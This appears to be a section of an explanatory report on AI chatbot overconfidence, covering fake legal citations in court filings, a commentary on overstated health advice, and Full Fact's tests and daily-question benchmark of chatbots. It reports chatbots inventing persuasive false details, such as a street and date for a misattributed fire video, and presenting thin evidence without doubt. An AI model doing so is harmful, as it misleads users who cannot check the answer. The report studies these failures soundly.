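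The trend in 2026 is encouraging but uncertain. Robert gives 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November, a pace that would bring the fourth quarter to about 200. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. If the use of AI in legal work is still growing, the rate per filing has fallen even faster than the count. However, the latest figures may rise as Charlotin finds more decisions, and courts can take months to rule on a filing. Errors may also be shifting toward the kinds that Hicks describes, which are harder for a court to spot.

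These counts record fake citations, which are wrong answers, but they don't measure overconfidence. The court record doesn't include the probability the model assigned to a citation or the confidence level it would have given if prompted for one. To estimate the harm from overconfidence alone, someone would need to know whether the lawyer would have checked the citation if the output had marked it as uncertain.

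### Health questions

People usually ask chatbots about symptoms or diets in private, where no one else is there to catch an error as an opposing lawyer might in court. In *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, McNeil (2026) argues that this lack of scrutiny makes overstatement more dangerous. McNeil's examples are everyday questions, such as whether magnesium helps with sleep, where the research is often thin. McNeil, who founded a company that offers another way to get health questions answered, says AI almost never answers such questions with "we don't know".

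This is commentary, not a clinical study, and it doesn't show that anyone came to harm. But it identifies a kind of uncertainty that most current metrics don't cover. When a model's answer about someone's birthday is uncertain, a correct date exists and an evaluator can check it. If researchers don't know whether a supplement works, "we don't know" is the correct answer, and a benchmark that counts it as an abstention would mark the most accurate response as a failure.

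The experiment by Kim and colleagues is better evidence that wording matters for medical questions, since hedges made people more accurate. But its participants were answering study questions, not deciding about their own treatment. A patient who sees "I'm not sure" might call a doctor, or might ignore correct advice to go to a hospital. Measuring the clinical harm from overconfidence would require tracking what patients do after reading overconfident answers and comparing them with patients who get the same answers with accurate expressions of doubt.

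### Full Fact's tests of chatbots

In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking several chatbots about claims its reporters were about to debunk. It identified 39 major errors in five months. In one of them, ChatGPT said that a video of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv. It named the street and gave the date on which an Israeli outlet had supposedly first posted the video. These details were false, but such details make an answer more persuasive.

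Full Fact's account also doesn't give the number of answers it checked, so the 39 errors can't be converted into an error rate. The questions were unusually hard too, since they concerned claims that had fooled people and that no one had yet debunked in print. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated Gemini models through a channel for developers, and said that when it retested the same claims on the Gemini website, Gemini consistently debunked them. OpenAI similarly said that the test didn't reflect the ordinary ChatGPT experience, and that Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images and videos themselves.

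Full Fact's later benchmark is more systematic. For its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions.

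The errors it did find often came from missing qualifications. Some chatbots presented old figures or policies as current. Several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ among its four nations. Adding a phrase such as "in England" would have corrected those answers and been much more useful than a general "I may be wrong".

According to the report's subtitle, chatbots have "a confidence problem", but none of the report's criteria measures confidence separately. Communicating uncertainty is part of a transparency criterion, which also covers citing good sources, admitting limitations and separating fact from opinion. A chatbot could therefore do poorly on transparency because of its citations alone. Asking the same 22 questions daily for ten weeks would produce 1,540 answers per chatbot, but because they cover so few questions, they are better evidence of consistency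 than of general accuracy.

Asking a chatbot the same question every day is most useful for checking its consistency. If it gives different answers on Sunday and Monday, at least one is usually wrong, unless the facts changed overnight. Someone who asks only on Sunday sees one fluent answer and has no reason to doubt it. Repeated sampling could have revealed the disagreement and lowered the confidence attached to that answer, but only if the developer had paid for the extra runs and shown the user the result.
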